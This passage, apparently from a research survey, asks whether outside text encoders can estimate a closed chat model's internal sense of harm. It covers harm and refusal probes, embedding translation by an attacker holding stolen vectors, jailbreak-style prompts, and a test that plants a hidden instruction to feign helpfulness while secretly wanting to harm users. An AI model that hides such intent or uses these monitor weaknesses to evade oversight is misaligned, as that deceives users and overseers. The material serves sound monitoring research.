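Concept vectors transferred much better between video classifiers trained without text. Vectors carried over using a rotation fitted on other actions changed the receiving model's top prediction to the intended action in 48% to 68% of clips.

### Why a rotation might be enough

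Identifiability theory allows two models to differ by any invertible linear map, so it doesn't explain why a rotation works so well. Murphy and Brostow give part of the reason. Most of the models they studied contain normalisation layers, which rescale every hidden state to a standard length. If we stretched a model's hidden states along one axis, normalisation would shrink some states more than others, and no later linear step could undo this. Rotating the states avoids the problem. The angles between a model's word vectors are therefore a property of the model rather than of an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

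This doesn't explain why two independently trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis explains it, since models that learned the same relations between concepts could differ only by a rotation. When they trained small image classifiers without normalisation layers, the rotation did as well relative to the best linear map as it did with them, so normalisation can't be the full explanation.

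Agreement between word vectors appeared in models trained all the way to an output with words or categories. It was mostly absent in image encoders trained without labels, even when the researchers added a classifier on top. In image encoders trained by contrast to match pictures with captions, the agreement came from the part that processes text. Murphy and Brostow did not test a text embedding model. These image encoders are the closest cases, because a text embedding model also has no output vocabulary and learns by contrast, and they give little reason to expect that the method would connect an embedding model to a chat model.

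Most of the words carried between models name simple things, and concepts such as harm or deceit may transfer differently. The closest evidence on such concepts comes from a smaller experiment with seven behavioural traits in four chat models. It used a rotation fitted on hidden states for single words to carry trait vectors from one model to another. On average, the carried vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own trait vectors.

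### Translating embeddings without paired texts

All the maps so far need both models' vectors for the same texts or words. Jha and colleagues removed this requirement with vec2vec, a method for translating between embedding models. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the documents nor the model that embedded them. The attacker has a different embedding model and knows only, for example, that the documents are in English.

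A translation network converts vectors from each model into a shared space and out again. With no correct translations to learn from, it trains on four other goals:

- *Adversarial loss:* a second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- *Reconstruction:* a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come back unchanged.
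- *Cycle consistency:* a vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return to where it started.
- *Vector space preservation:* translation should keep the pattern of inner products between pairs of texts.

The first three goals alone allow some bad translations. A translator could swap every text about cooking with one about football, as long as it swapped them back when translating in the other direction. The fourth goal discourages this, because cooking is closer to farming than football is, and the swap would change those relations. When Jha and colleagues removed this goal for one pair of models, the share of texts whose translation was closest to the correct vector fell from 91% to zero. Removing cycle consistency had the same effect.

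Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million embeddings from each model, using different passages from Wikipedia-based question-and-answer data for each. They then translated new embeddings and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. For pairs of embedding models built on different base models, it was right 82% to 100% of the time, while comparing the untranslated vectors directly almost never worked. *Optimal transport*, a family of methods for matching two sets of points, also almost never worked, even though they gave it the set of correct answers to match against. Three of the embedding models were built on BERT, and for pairs of those, comparing the untranslated vectors was already right at least 99% of the time, which left little for translation to improve.

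Performance fell on unfamiliar text. For models with different bases, accuracy was still 53% to 100% on tweets, with 800 candidates, but 1% to 60% on hospital records. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% when translating to or from CLIP, which embeds both images and text. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

Cosine similarity did not reveal these failures. For translations from GTR to another embedding model, E5, the average cosine with the correct vector was 0.83 on the original kind of text and 0.82 on hospital records, but accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. Embeddings from one model often share a large common component, which makes even unrelated vectors look similar. Hospital records are probably also so alike that a small translation error points to the wrong patient. Requests that differ only in intent would pose the same difficulty.

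Broad information survives translation better than detail. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of 50 company emails from one model to another, then turned them back into text. For some pairs of models, the text revealed something about the original email in up to 80% of cases, according to GPT-4o. With hospital records and models built on different bases, a disease from the patient's record was among the ten best guesses only 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% when they used a model's real embeddings.

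### A simpler translator

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the translation network with a single, nearly rotational linear map. The method groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models by comparing how similar each one is to the other clusters in its own model. It repeats this 30 times because any one matching may be wrong. It then describes each text by its similarity to the matched clusters, uses those descriptions to pair texts that are roughly alike, and fits a rotation to the pairs. Repeated rounds of matching and refitting improve the map.

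Accuracy was 96% to 100% on the same pairs of models. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics card. The simpler map also needed far less data, about 26,000 embeddings from each model. On one pair of models, some runs settled on a worse solution with about 90% accuracy, but using 30 clusters made this rarer. Of the original experiments, Dar repeated only the one on question-and-answer data, so we don't know whether the simpler map would do better on hospital records.

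The success of a linear map is good evidence that embedding models arrange texts in similar ways. But finding the right text among 8,192 is easier than recovering its vector. After subtracting each model's average vector, Dar found a cosine of only 0.49 to 0.71 between translated and correct vectors. At a cosine of 0.5, the translated vector accounts for a quarter of the correct vector's squared length. That is enough to tell one passage from thousands of others, but the missing three-quarters could easily include a particular concept.

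Both methods also translate only between embedding models, which have similar training objectives. Jha and colleagues limit their strong version of the Platonic hypothesis to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, so it does not cover a chat model's hidden states.

### What the methods need from the target

| Method | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|
| Linear map on neutral texts (Sadeghi and Becker) | Hidden states for about 16,000 chosen texts, including those used to set the penalty |
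| Rotation of word vectors (Murphy and Brostow) | The weights, to compute derivatives through the later layers |
| vec2vec (Jha and colleagues) | At least 50,000 or so vectors, but no texts and no queries |
| mini-vec2vec (Dar) | About 26,000 vectors, but no texts and no queries |

The auditor has none of these, and transcripts do not contain hidden states, however many she collects. A stolen database would not help her either, because its vectors would normally come from an embedding model, not the chat model she is investigating.

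Suppose the developer agreed to release the closed model's hidden states for 16,000 Wikipedia sentences. This would reveal little about the model's sensitive behaviour, but it would let an outside researcher fit maps in both directions between her encoder and the closed model. She still couldn't score new requests by carrying her encoder's harm probe over to the closed model, because the probe would need the closed model's hidden states for those requests, which she can't see.

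She could estimate them by sending her encoder's vectors through the forward map. In the two-number example, her encoder would represent the first harmful request as (4, 1), the map would turn this into (1, 1), and the carried probe (3, 10) would give it a score of 13, the same score her own probe gave it. The scores match because the probe rule translates hidden states back into her encoder's space, which undoes the forward map. With imperfect maps she would get a noisier version of her own score, which she could easily mistake for an independent reading of the closed model.

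To avoid circular reasoning, she needs information about harm that comes from the target itself. The developer could run her carried probe on the closed model and send back the scores, or give her the model's own harm direction to apply to her estimated hidden states. The second option would save the developer from processing every request, but its accuracy would depend on how well the map fits harmful requests. Sadeghi and Becker's maps lost much of their accuracy when applied to questions and reviews instead of Wikipedia text, so a good fit on neutral sentences would not be enough to show that her map fits harmful requests.

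## Whether outside encoders track a model's sense of harm

We can compare how well an outside encoder and a target model's hidden states detect harm by training a probe on each with the same labelled requests, without fitting a map between the two. The result depends on where in the target we read its hidden states, because they can reflect both how harmful a request is and whether the model is about to refuse it.

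### Judging a request and planning to refuse it

Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last template token before the reply. The template consists of formatting tokens that are the same for every request.

Researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that a model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared these averages with the hidden states of the exceptions, harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, the exceptions tended to be near the average that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the template that follows the request, they tended to be near the average that matched the model's response. So the model seems to encode whether the request is harmful first and, a few tokens later, whether it will refuse.

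Part of this evidence is flawed. Zhao and colleagues decided which requests counted as answered at the first position by running the models without the template's final tokens, which makes them refuse less often. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that the replies mostly became incoherent, not compliant. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model had actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Mishra and colleagues therefore used the full template in their own tests and still found a difference between the two positions.

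In their post, Zhao and colleagues add that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. So an outside encoder that matches a target model's harm scores on violent requests may not match them on fraud.

Latent Guard, their monitor, computes this score from the hidden states h at the end of the request:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

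Latent Guard, which uses the model's hidden states, flags a request if its score is zero or higher. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, an outside classifier. If hidden states really contain that much more about harm than an outside classifier can find in the text, an outside encoder is unlikely to be a good substitute for them.

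### Fifteen models and 38 readers

Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2, with up to 32 billion parameters. They built 38 *readers*, methods for turning hidden states into a harm score. Each of the two positions had 19 readers, including several versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and four directions designed to detect refusal. The training sets ranged from 100 to 2,000 examples each of harmful and harmless requests.

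For comparison, they used the text baseline, Llama Guard 3 and two embedding classifiers (a logistic regression and a small neural network). Both classifiers used vectors from all-mpnet-base-v2, an open sentence-embedding model.

All of these methods scored high on new prompts from the same sources as the training data, so those prompts could not distinguish them. The hidden-state monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998, the embedding classifiers 0.98 to 0.99, and the text baseline 0.96 to 0.98, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to identify the harmful requests.

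Mishra and colleagues therefore assembled 2,248 reworded requests whose surface is misleading. Of the harmful ones, 662 use changes such as slang, dialect or misspelling, 750 include an argument that makes the request sound legitimate, and 300 have a jailbreak-style wrapping. Of the harmless ones, 300 have the same kind of wrapping and 236 contain a violent or criminal-sounding word, like the request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

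### Which readings follow the model's decision

The first experiment tested on 1,048 other prompts whether Latent Guard's score follows each model's own refusals. The median disagreement statistic, which is zero for any score the models share, was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template. The latter is about half the reference value of 0.45.

Without controlling for how often other models refuse each prompt, the test would have overstated how closely Latent Guard's score follows the target model's own decisions. Among harmful prompts, the score at the end of the request ranked refused prompts above answered ones with an AUROC of 0.71. The text baseline reached 0.62 without using any hidden states, because models in general are more likely to refuse requests that look harmful. When Mishra and colleagues compared only prompts that equally many other models had refused,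 Latent Guard's AUROC fell to 0.59 at the end of the request and from 0.90 to 0.76 at the end of the template, so much more of the score at the end of the template was specific to the model.

Even readers designed to detect the refusal decision picked up little of it at the end of the request. On the reworded prompts, all 19 readers at that position had a disagreement statistic between 0.05 and 0.15, while the four refusal directions scored 0.44 to 0.48 at the end of the template. The small signal at the end of the request is probably real, since Latent Guard's confidence interval excludes zero. In six models, most of which refuse often, Latent Guard's score also separated the harmless requests that the model refused from those it answered.

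A low disagreement statistic doesn't show that all models give a request the same score, because it would also be near zero if each model's score contained its own errors unrelated to its refusals. Latent Guard behaves very differently from model to model at its standard threshold. On the jailbreak-style prompts, it missed 11% of the harmful ones and flagged 79% of the harmless ones in Gemma-3-12B, while in Qwen3-32B it missed 80% and flagged 3%. Neither result is much better than guessing, but an outside encoder that reproduced Latent Guard's verdicts for Gemma would mispredict most of Latent Guard's verdicts for Qwen.

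### Detecting harm after rewording

The second experiment measured how well the readers applied at the end of the request detect harm in the reworded prompts. All the methods in the table except Llama Guard 3 were trained on the same 2,000 examples of each class. The figures are medians over the 15 models. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts a method catches with its threshold set to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The models themselves refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts.

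| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Target's hidden states | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Target's hidden states | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe | Target's hidden states | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Text baseline | Words and word pairs | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Embedding classifier (logistic regression) | Embedding of the request | 0.794 | 32.7% |
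| Embedding classifier (neural network) | Embedding of the request | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | The request | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The linear probe beat the comparable embedding classifier by 0.015, but the difference was clear in only three models and reversed in one. The two neural networks were nearly tied. With 500 examples of each class, embeddings scored 0.80 and the best hidden-state reader scored 0.77. At this position, a general embedding model can therefore detect harm about as well as simple probes on the target model.

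Mishra and colleagues conclude that the hidden states at the end of the request contain a judgment of harm that the wording supports, and that an embedding classifier can learn this judgment from the same labels. In Ashuach and colleagues' terms, the judgment is mostly public. The decision to refuse is at least partly private, and an embedding classifier trained on harm labels cannot track it.

This is good evidence for the text claim (that an outside encoder can detect harm in the request), but it doesn't establish the score claim (that the encoder predicts the target's internal harm score). Suppose a hidden-state probe and an embedding classifier each catch 80 of 100 harmful requests. They could catch the same 80, or each could miss a different 20, so that both catch only 60 of the same requests. The AUROCs in the table compare each method with the correct labels, not with one another.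 To test the score claim, a researcher would need to check how well the embedding score predicts the probe's score on each prompt, including the prompts the probe gets wrong.

An outside model can be too accurate to stand in for the target. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a request and a written definition of harm and returns a probability. Jev had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts, better than any hidden-state reader. The text evidently contained signs of harm that the probes did not recover from the targets' hidden states. Jev's score is the better choice for a regulator who wants to find harmful requests, but it is a poor estimate of a target probe's output because Jev is often right when the probe is wrong.

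### Why Latent Guard first looked better than Llama Guard

Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 beat the published version of Latent Guard in all 15 models, by 0.186 in AUROC overall and by 0.119 on persuasively framed prompts. This comparison seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result for persuasion.

Much of the conflict probably comes from thresholds. Persuasive framing hardly changed how well Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but it lowered their scores. Of the requests Llama Guard 3 flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they were framed persuasively. Its accuracy at a fixed threshold can therefore be very low even though its ranking is good.

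The choice of harmless prompts also matters. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary harmless requests, their best-trained linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful requests that models had answered, and 79% of the jailbreak-style ones. This reproduces Zhao and colleagues' observation that signs of harm can remain in the hidden states after a jailbreak succeeds. But the same probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, so it was reacting to the unusual wording as well as to the harm. The models had refused only 4.5% of those prompts.

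### Reading the plan just before the reply

When Mishra and colleagues moved Latent Guard to the end of the template, its AUROC rose to 0.779. It caught 44% of the harmful prompts and beat the model's own refusals in 12 of 15 models. Their other results suggest that Latent Guard is mostly reading the decision to refuse in more detail, although the improvement looks like private information about harm that an outside encoder would miss.

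A standard refusal direction caught almost exactly as many harmful prompts. Training the linear probe on more harm labels made it worse, though more labels should have helped if the hidden states at this position contained a better judgment of harm. With 100 examples of each class, the probe caught 8 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. With 2,000 examples it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12, because it had learned from the extra labels to rely less on the plan to refuse.

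The score just before the reply can outperform the refusal decision it copies because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A separate check of 135 replies to harmful requests that they had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were refusals in different words, or gave partial or sanitised answers. The score picks up many of these near-refusals. It also flags some requests that the model fully complies with, though these seem to be a minority.

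Across all 38 readers, every one with a disagreement statistic of at least 0.25 caught more harm than the models' refusals, and no reader at or below 0.18 reliably did. An embedding model cannot provide this advantage. But the readers that have it also share the model's blind spots. When Gemma-3-12B answered a request about invoice fraud that presented itself as fraud prevention, for example, Latent Guard flagged it at neither position. (Llama Guard 3 missed it too.)

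### Where hidden states do better

Hidden states clearly outperformed embeddings on two kinds of prompt. On persuasively framed requests, the linear probe at the end of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and Mishra and colleagues found the advantage in all 15 models. An embedding has to represent the justification as well as the request, which may dilute the signs of harm, though they did not test this explanation.

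This advantage required 2,000 labelled examples of each class. Latent Guard, which only compares averages, lost 0.10 to 0.37 in AUROC when requests had a persuasive framing, and more data did not fix this. The hidden states contained the information, but not along the simplest harm direction.

The linear probe also did better at handling harmless requests with alarming words. Mishra and colleagues used only these requests to set each method's threshold, so that the method flagged as many of them as the model refused. At that threshold, the probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model refused, while the embedding neural network and Llama Guard 3 each caught only about 3 points more. Unlike the embedding classifier, the probe had learned to discount alarming words, although both had trained on the same examples.

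But at that threshold, the linear probe also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused only 4% of them. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on those prompts instead, the probe caught 8 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. The probe's false alarms had shifted from one kind of harmless prompt to another. It had already been trained on many alarming but harmless requests like these.

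These exceptions matter for the score claim whether or not they make a useful monitor. An auditor who used an embedding classifier to estimate the target's internal harm score would probably get estimates that were too low for harmful requests with a persuasive framing and too high for harmless requests with alarming words. These are also the cases where she would most want to know what the target represents.

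However, hidden states do not reliably capture every subtle distinction. *The Entanglement Wall* tested probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request about the same topic.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) explains that a probe can score each harmful request above its harmless partner and still be of little use, because the scores of different pairs overlap. Suppose a harmful request about explosives scores 9 and its partner 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and its partner 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request will also flag the harmless explosives request. Mishra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 on their same-topic pairs. If an embedding classifier fails such a test, we can't assume that a probe on the target would have passed it.

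### Whether models have a single harm direction

Other researchers give more weight to hidden states, partly because harm directions appear in so many models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studied 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model without safety training, a chat model, and an "abliterated" version of the chat model with the refusal direction removed. Directions fitted on 100 examples of each class averaged an AUROC of 0.982. The abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models, so recognising harm in these prompts did not depend on the ability to refuse.

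In three of the four families, the base model's harm direction also worked almost as well in the chat model as the chat model's own, losing at most 0.010 AUROC. This suggests that models learn much of what they represent about harm from ordinary text. If so, an outside encoder without safety training could learn it too. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* supports the same conclusion.

This exploratory post on AI2's OLMo models describes harm directions that change most in size early in pretraining and then stabilise. Directions from after pretraining steered the finished chat model much more than those from late in pretraining, which had only a modest effect. Later training may mainly change how the model uses the direction.

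Gemma-3 was the exception in Llorente-Saguer's study. The harm directions of its base and chat models were 73° apart, where 0° means identical and 90° means unrelated. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's direction detected only 18% of harmful prompts in the chat model, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. Harm was still easy to detect in both models using each model's own direction.

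The direction also depends on how researchers extract it. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared two methods at the same layer. The first took the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, and the second took the hidden state at the end of the template. The resulting directions were also about 73° apart (a cosine of 0.3), yet each had an AUROC above 0.9 on hidden states extracted by the other method. Removing the second method's direction from the hidden states barely affected detection by the first method.

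Zhao and colleagues found refusal at the end of the template, so the two methods may differ partly because one reads the model's judgment of harm and the other reads its plan to refuse. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the methods show two views of one feature or two separate features. *HARC* (2026) compared the harm and refusal directions in five model families and found that they were clearly separate within the prompt in Llama and Gemma, but more entangled in Mistral and Qwen.

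*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports much greater stability. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a harm direction at every layer of models from four families, and directions from different random parts of the training data had cosines above 0.97. But random parts of one dataset contain the same kinds of prompt, so this shows only that the sample was large enough. The direction varies more across different kinds of prompt. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harm directions from one method of attacking a model over several turns worked moderately well on other methods, although the directions for different methods had low cosine similarity.

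An outside encoder could therefore match a target's harm score well for one extraction method or set of training prompts and badly for another.

### Whether a readable direction adds anything to the text

A stable direction with a high AUROC may still reflect a simple feature of the text rather than harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful request from one source ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any directions. Two safety classifiers that take only the text as input, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, did better than the probes on the same test, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.998.

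Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, argue that outside classifiers miss information that the target's hidden states contain. They trained a small neural network, or probe, on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On the safety dataset AEGIS 2.0, the probe had an F1 of 83.5%, compared with 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.) But they trained the probe on examples from AEGIS 2.0 and didn't train a text or embedding classifier on the same examples. The result shows that the probe is a good classifier, but it doesn't show that the probe found anything an embedding model would have missed.

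Mohammad and Bayazıt's evidence is somewhat stronger. They tracked the harm score from layer to layer. For harmful prompts, it started near zero, rose through the middle layers and was highest near the end, while for harmless prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. A classifier based on the shape of this curve had an average F1 of 84.7% to 89.3% across eight datasets, depending on the model. A linear classifier on the model's embedding layer, before any later processing, scored 4 to 7 points lower.

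The later layers therefore add something to the model's starting vectors. But Mohammad and Bayazıt did not include a separate embedding model, which would also process the whole text. The comparison by Mishra and colleagues also leaves open whether hidden states have an advantage over embeddings, because each probe read a single layer at a single position. They could if a judgment is spread over several positions or is visible only in how the score changes between layers.

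### From a readable judgment to a decision

Harm is usually readable in earlier layers than the model's decision about how to reply. Mishra and colleagues found that, at the end of the template, Latent Guard's disagreement statistic was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of layers and 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%. The early layers contained a judgment largely independent of each model's decision, which appeared later. Usama and Chang found a similar pattern on reasoning problems, where models were more alike before the layer at which a probe could predict success than after it.

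In *SafeDepth*, a study of models that skip some layers to save computation, Li and Harris (2026) tested how much the later layers matter. A probe on the last input token detected harm with an AUROC of 0.946 by layer 16 of 32. But 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive harm score at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then made the model skip or run a single later layer. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a layer that the model would have skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals didn't change, so a single layer rarely determines the outcome. When it does, even an outside encoder that predicted the layer-16 harm score perfectly would miss the change in the reply, because that score is the same before and after.

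In another test, they took the layer-16 hidden state from a request for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws and inserted it into a request for a tutorial on fixing them. The model began with something like a refusal but still explained how to fix the flaws. Inserting a random vector of the same length did not produce this opening. This is a single example, but it suggests that information in the middle layers can push the model towards refusing without changing its understanding of the task.

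How a model gets from judgment to decision depends partly on chance events in its training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 base models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 training datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their pretraining random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

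| What two models have in common | Correlation between their non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same data, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different data and pretraining run | 0.779 |

Squaring these correlations shows that one model can account for 97% of the variation in another's rates when both are copies from the same pretraining run, but only 66% when they come from separate runs on the same data. Much of the remaining similarity comes from some jailbreaks being stronger and some requests being harder to refuse in general. On a subset of prompts where Chang and colleagues could subtract both effects, the gap between same-run and separate-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

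These models are small, and larger ones may vary less. But if the pattern holds for larger models, even an outside model with the same architecture, data and safety training as the target would mispredict many of its refusals. An embedding model trained on any one model's refusals could learn the patterns that models share. To teach it the rest, the auditor would need refusal labels from the closed model, and she would have to collect new ones if the developer pretrained that model again.

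## Intent, knowledge and other things the text may not show

A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful no matter which model receives it, but other properties belong to the model rather than the text. Examples are whether Llama can name the mayor of a small town, whether a model is following a hidden instruction, and whether it is about to break a rule. An outside encoder can predict these only if the text contains clues to them or if the encoder resembles the target model in the relevant way.

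### Whether a model will answer correctly

Correctness is the cleanest test, because researchers can check it and models differ in which questions they get right. Ashuach and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as target models. They tested factual recall with Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and mathematics with MATH and GSM1K. They left out the documents that normally come with HotpotQA so that the models had to answer from memory.

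The probes read every fifth layer's hidden state at the question's last token, before the model began its answer. For each target, the researchers trained a self-probe and external probes on the other two chat models and on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model of similar size.

On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. On factual questions, they did slightly better than the embedding probes, but for two of the three targets they only matched the best probe on another chat model. For the third, Gemma, the self-probe did better, but Gemma's hidden states were also unusually good at predicting the other models' results, so Gemma may represent questions better in general. In mathematics, probes on the embedding model and on the other chat models matched the self-probes.

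On the disagreement sets, however, where the target and the outside chat model had opposite results, self-probes beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset. The margin was about 5% of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, so the gain in AUROC was smaller. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the outside models, the gain for the three original targets was 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine differences were no longer statistically significant.

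These figures also imply that no probe did well on the disagreement sets. With Gemma as the target on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which puts the external probe's AUROC at 0.50 and the self-probe's at about 0.53. Across all nine combinations, the same calculation puts the self-probes' AUROC at roughly 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. The private signal seems to be real, but these probes could extract little of it even with full access to the hidden states.

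The disagreement test may also exaggerate the self-probe's advantage. The outside model's signs of its own success help an external probe on ordinary questions but always mislead it on the questions in this test. Part of the gap could therefore come from this handicap rather than from anything in the target.

An embedding model doesn't answer questions, so the probe can't be misled by whether the model itself would get them right. Scoring the embedding probe on questions where two chat models disagree would therefore be a fairer test, and more useful to our auditor. But Ashuach and colleagues compared only chat models on the disagreement sets. Their direct evidence that an embedding model misses something about a target's knowledge is the small gap on the full factual sets.

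The self-probe's advantage on factual disagreements was around zero in the early layers, became reliably positive 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and kept growing after that. This fits the idea that the private signal comes from retrieving the fact, which a model does gradually as it processes the question. With Qwen-3-32B as the target, the self-probe had a similar advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not on Mintaka.

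In mathematics, self-probes had no consistent advantage at any depth. External probes did better at most layers on GSM1K, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends largely on its structure, which any capable model can pick up, whereas whether a model remembers a fact depends more on its particular training.

Even for facts, much of the signal was in the vocabulary. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran that list through the target, and trained probes on the hidden states. The probes kept 54% to 75% of the original above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. An obscure name suggests the target may answer wrongly, and any reader can use that clue. On GSM1K, the AUROC fell to chance, since words like "savings account" don't indicate how many steps a problem takes.

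### Earlier disputes over self-knowledge

This experiment followed a longer dispute about whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B had an accuracy advantage of 17% over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally stronger. The advantage held only for simple tasks, and the models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories.

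Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model can appear to know itself because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random seed, so similarity between models explained the apparent self-knowledge.

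*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different objection, that a model could pass Binder and colleagues' test by internally working out its reply and then reading off the second character. That would use private information without requiring the model to represent anything about its own thinking.

Neither objection makes an unrelated outside encoder a better stand-in. If a model predicts itself by simulating its own reply, an encoder with different weights can't run that simulation. Song and colleagues' result is more encouraging for the use of outside models, because it suggests that a model closely related to the target might do nearly as well as the target itself.

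Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that a model had no advantage in predicting whether its own answers would be correct. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors also had the answer, Qwen did better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

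Xiao and colleagues also trained one small model on the past results of eight models. It beat eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's results, by 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. Knowing what models had answered correctly in the past was more useful for prediction than being the model whose answers were predicted. But these comparisons used full test sets, where agreement between models can hide a signal available only to the model itself, so they don't contradict the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found in cases where models disagreed.

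Later results remain mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of counterfactual experiments on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's results as accurately as the other predicted its own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour more than explanations from models in other families, including stronger models.

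*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models are better at explaining their own internal features than other models are, and that explainers did better the more similar they were to the target. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile much of this, which is that a model has access to its own learned abstractions and can use them to predict itself without being aware of how it works.

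The most useful pattern for choosing an outside encoder is probably that self-advantages appear when the answer depends on a detail peculiar to one model, such as an exact character or a remembered fact, and tend to vanish when it depends on how hard the question is. The counterfactual result doesn't fit neatly, because a model's reaction to a changed prompt should be fairly specific to that model.

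### Detecting a hidden instruction in a model's answers

So far the outside encoder has read only the question. The model's reply carries more information, because the model wrote it while following whatever instructions it had. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tested whether a different model could recover those instructions from harmless-looking replies.

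Amram gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a chat model from AI2, a hidden prompt describing a secret desire to harm the user. The prompt added that the model currently had no opportunity to do so and should therefore act helpful and honest. Olmo then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Filters removed any answer that mentioned harm or seemed unlike an ordinary assistant's.

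To detect the prompt, Amram used a base model, meaning one trained to predict text but not yet trained to be an assistant. The base model read each answer after a header describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and again after a neutral header. The score for an answer x is

score(x) = log P(x | harmful header, question) − log P(x | neutral header, question)

A positive score means the answer is more likely under the harmful description. The method requires two written descriptions, but no trained probe or labeled examples.

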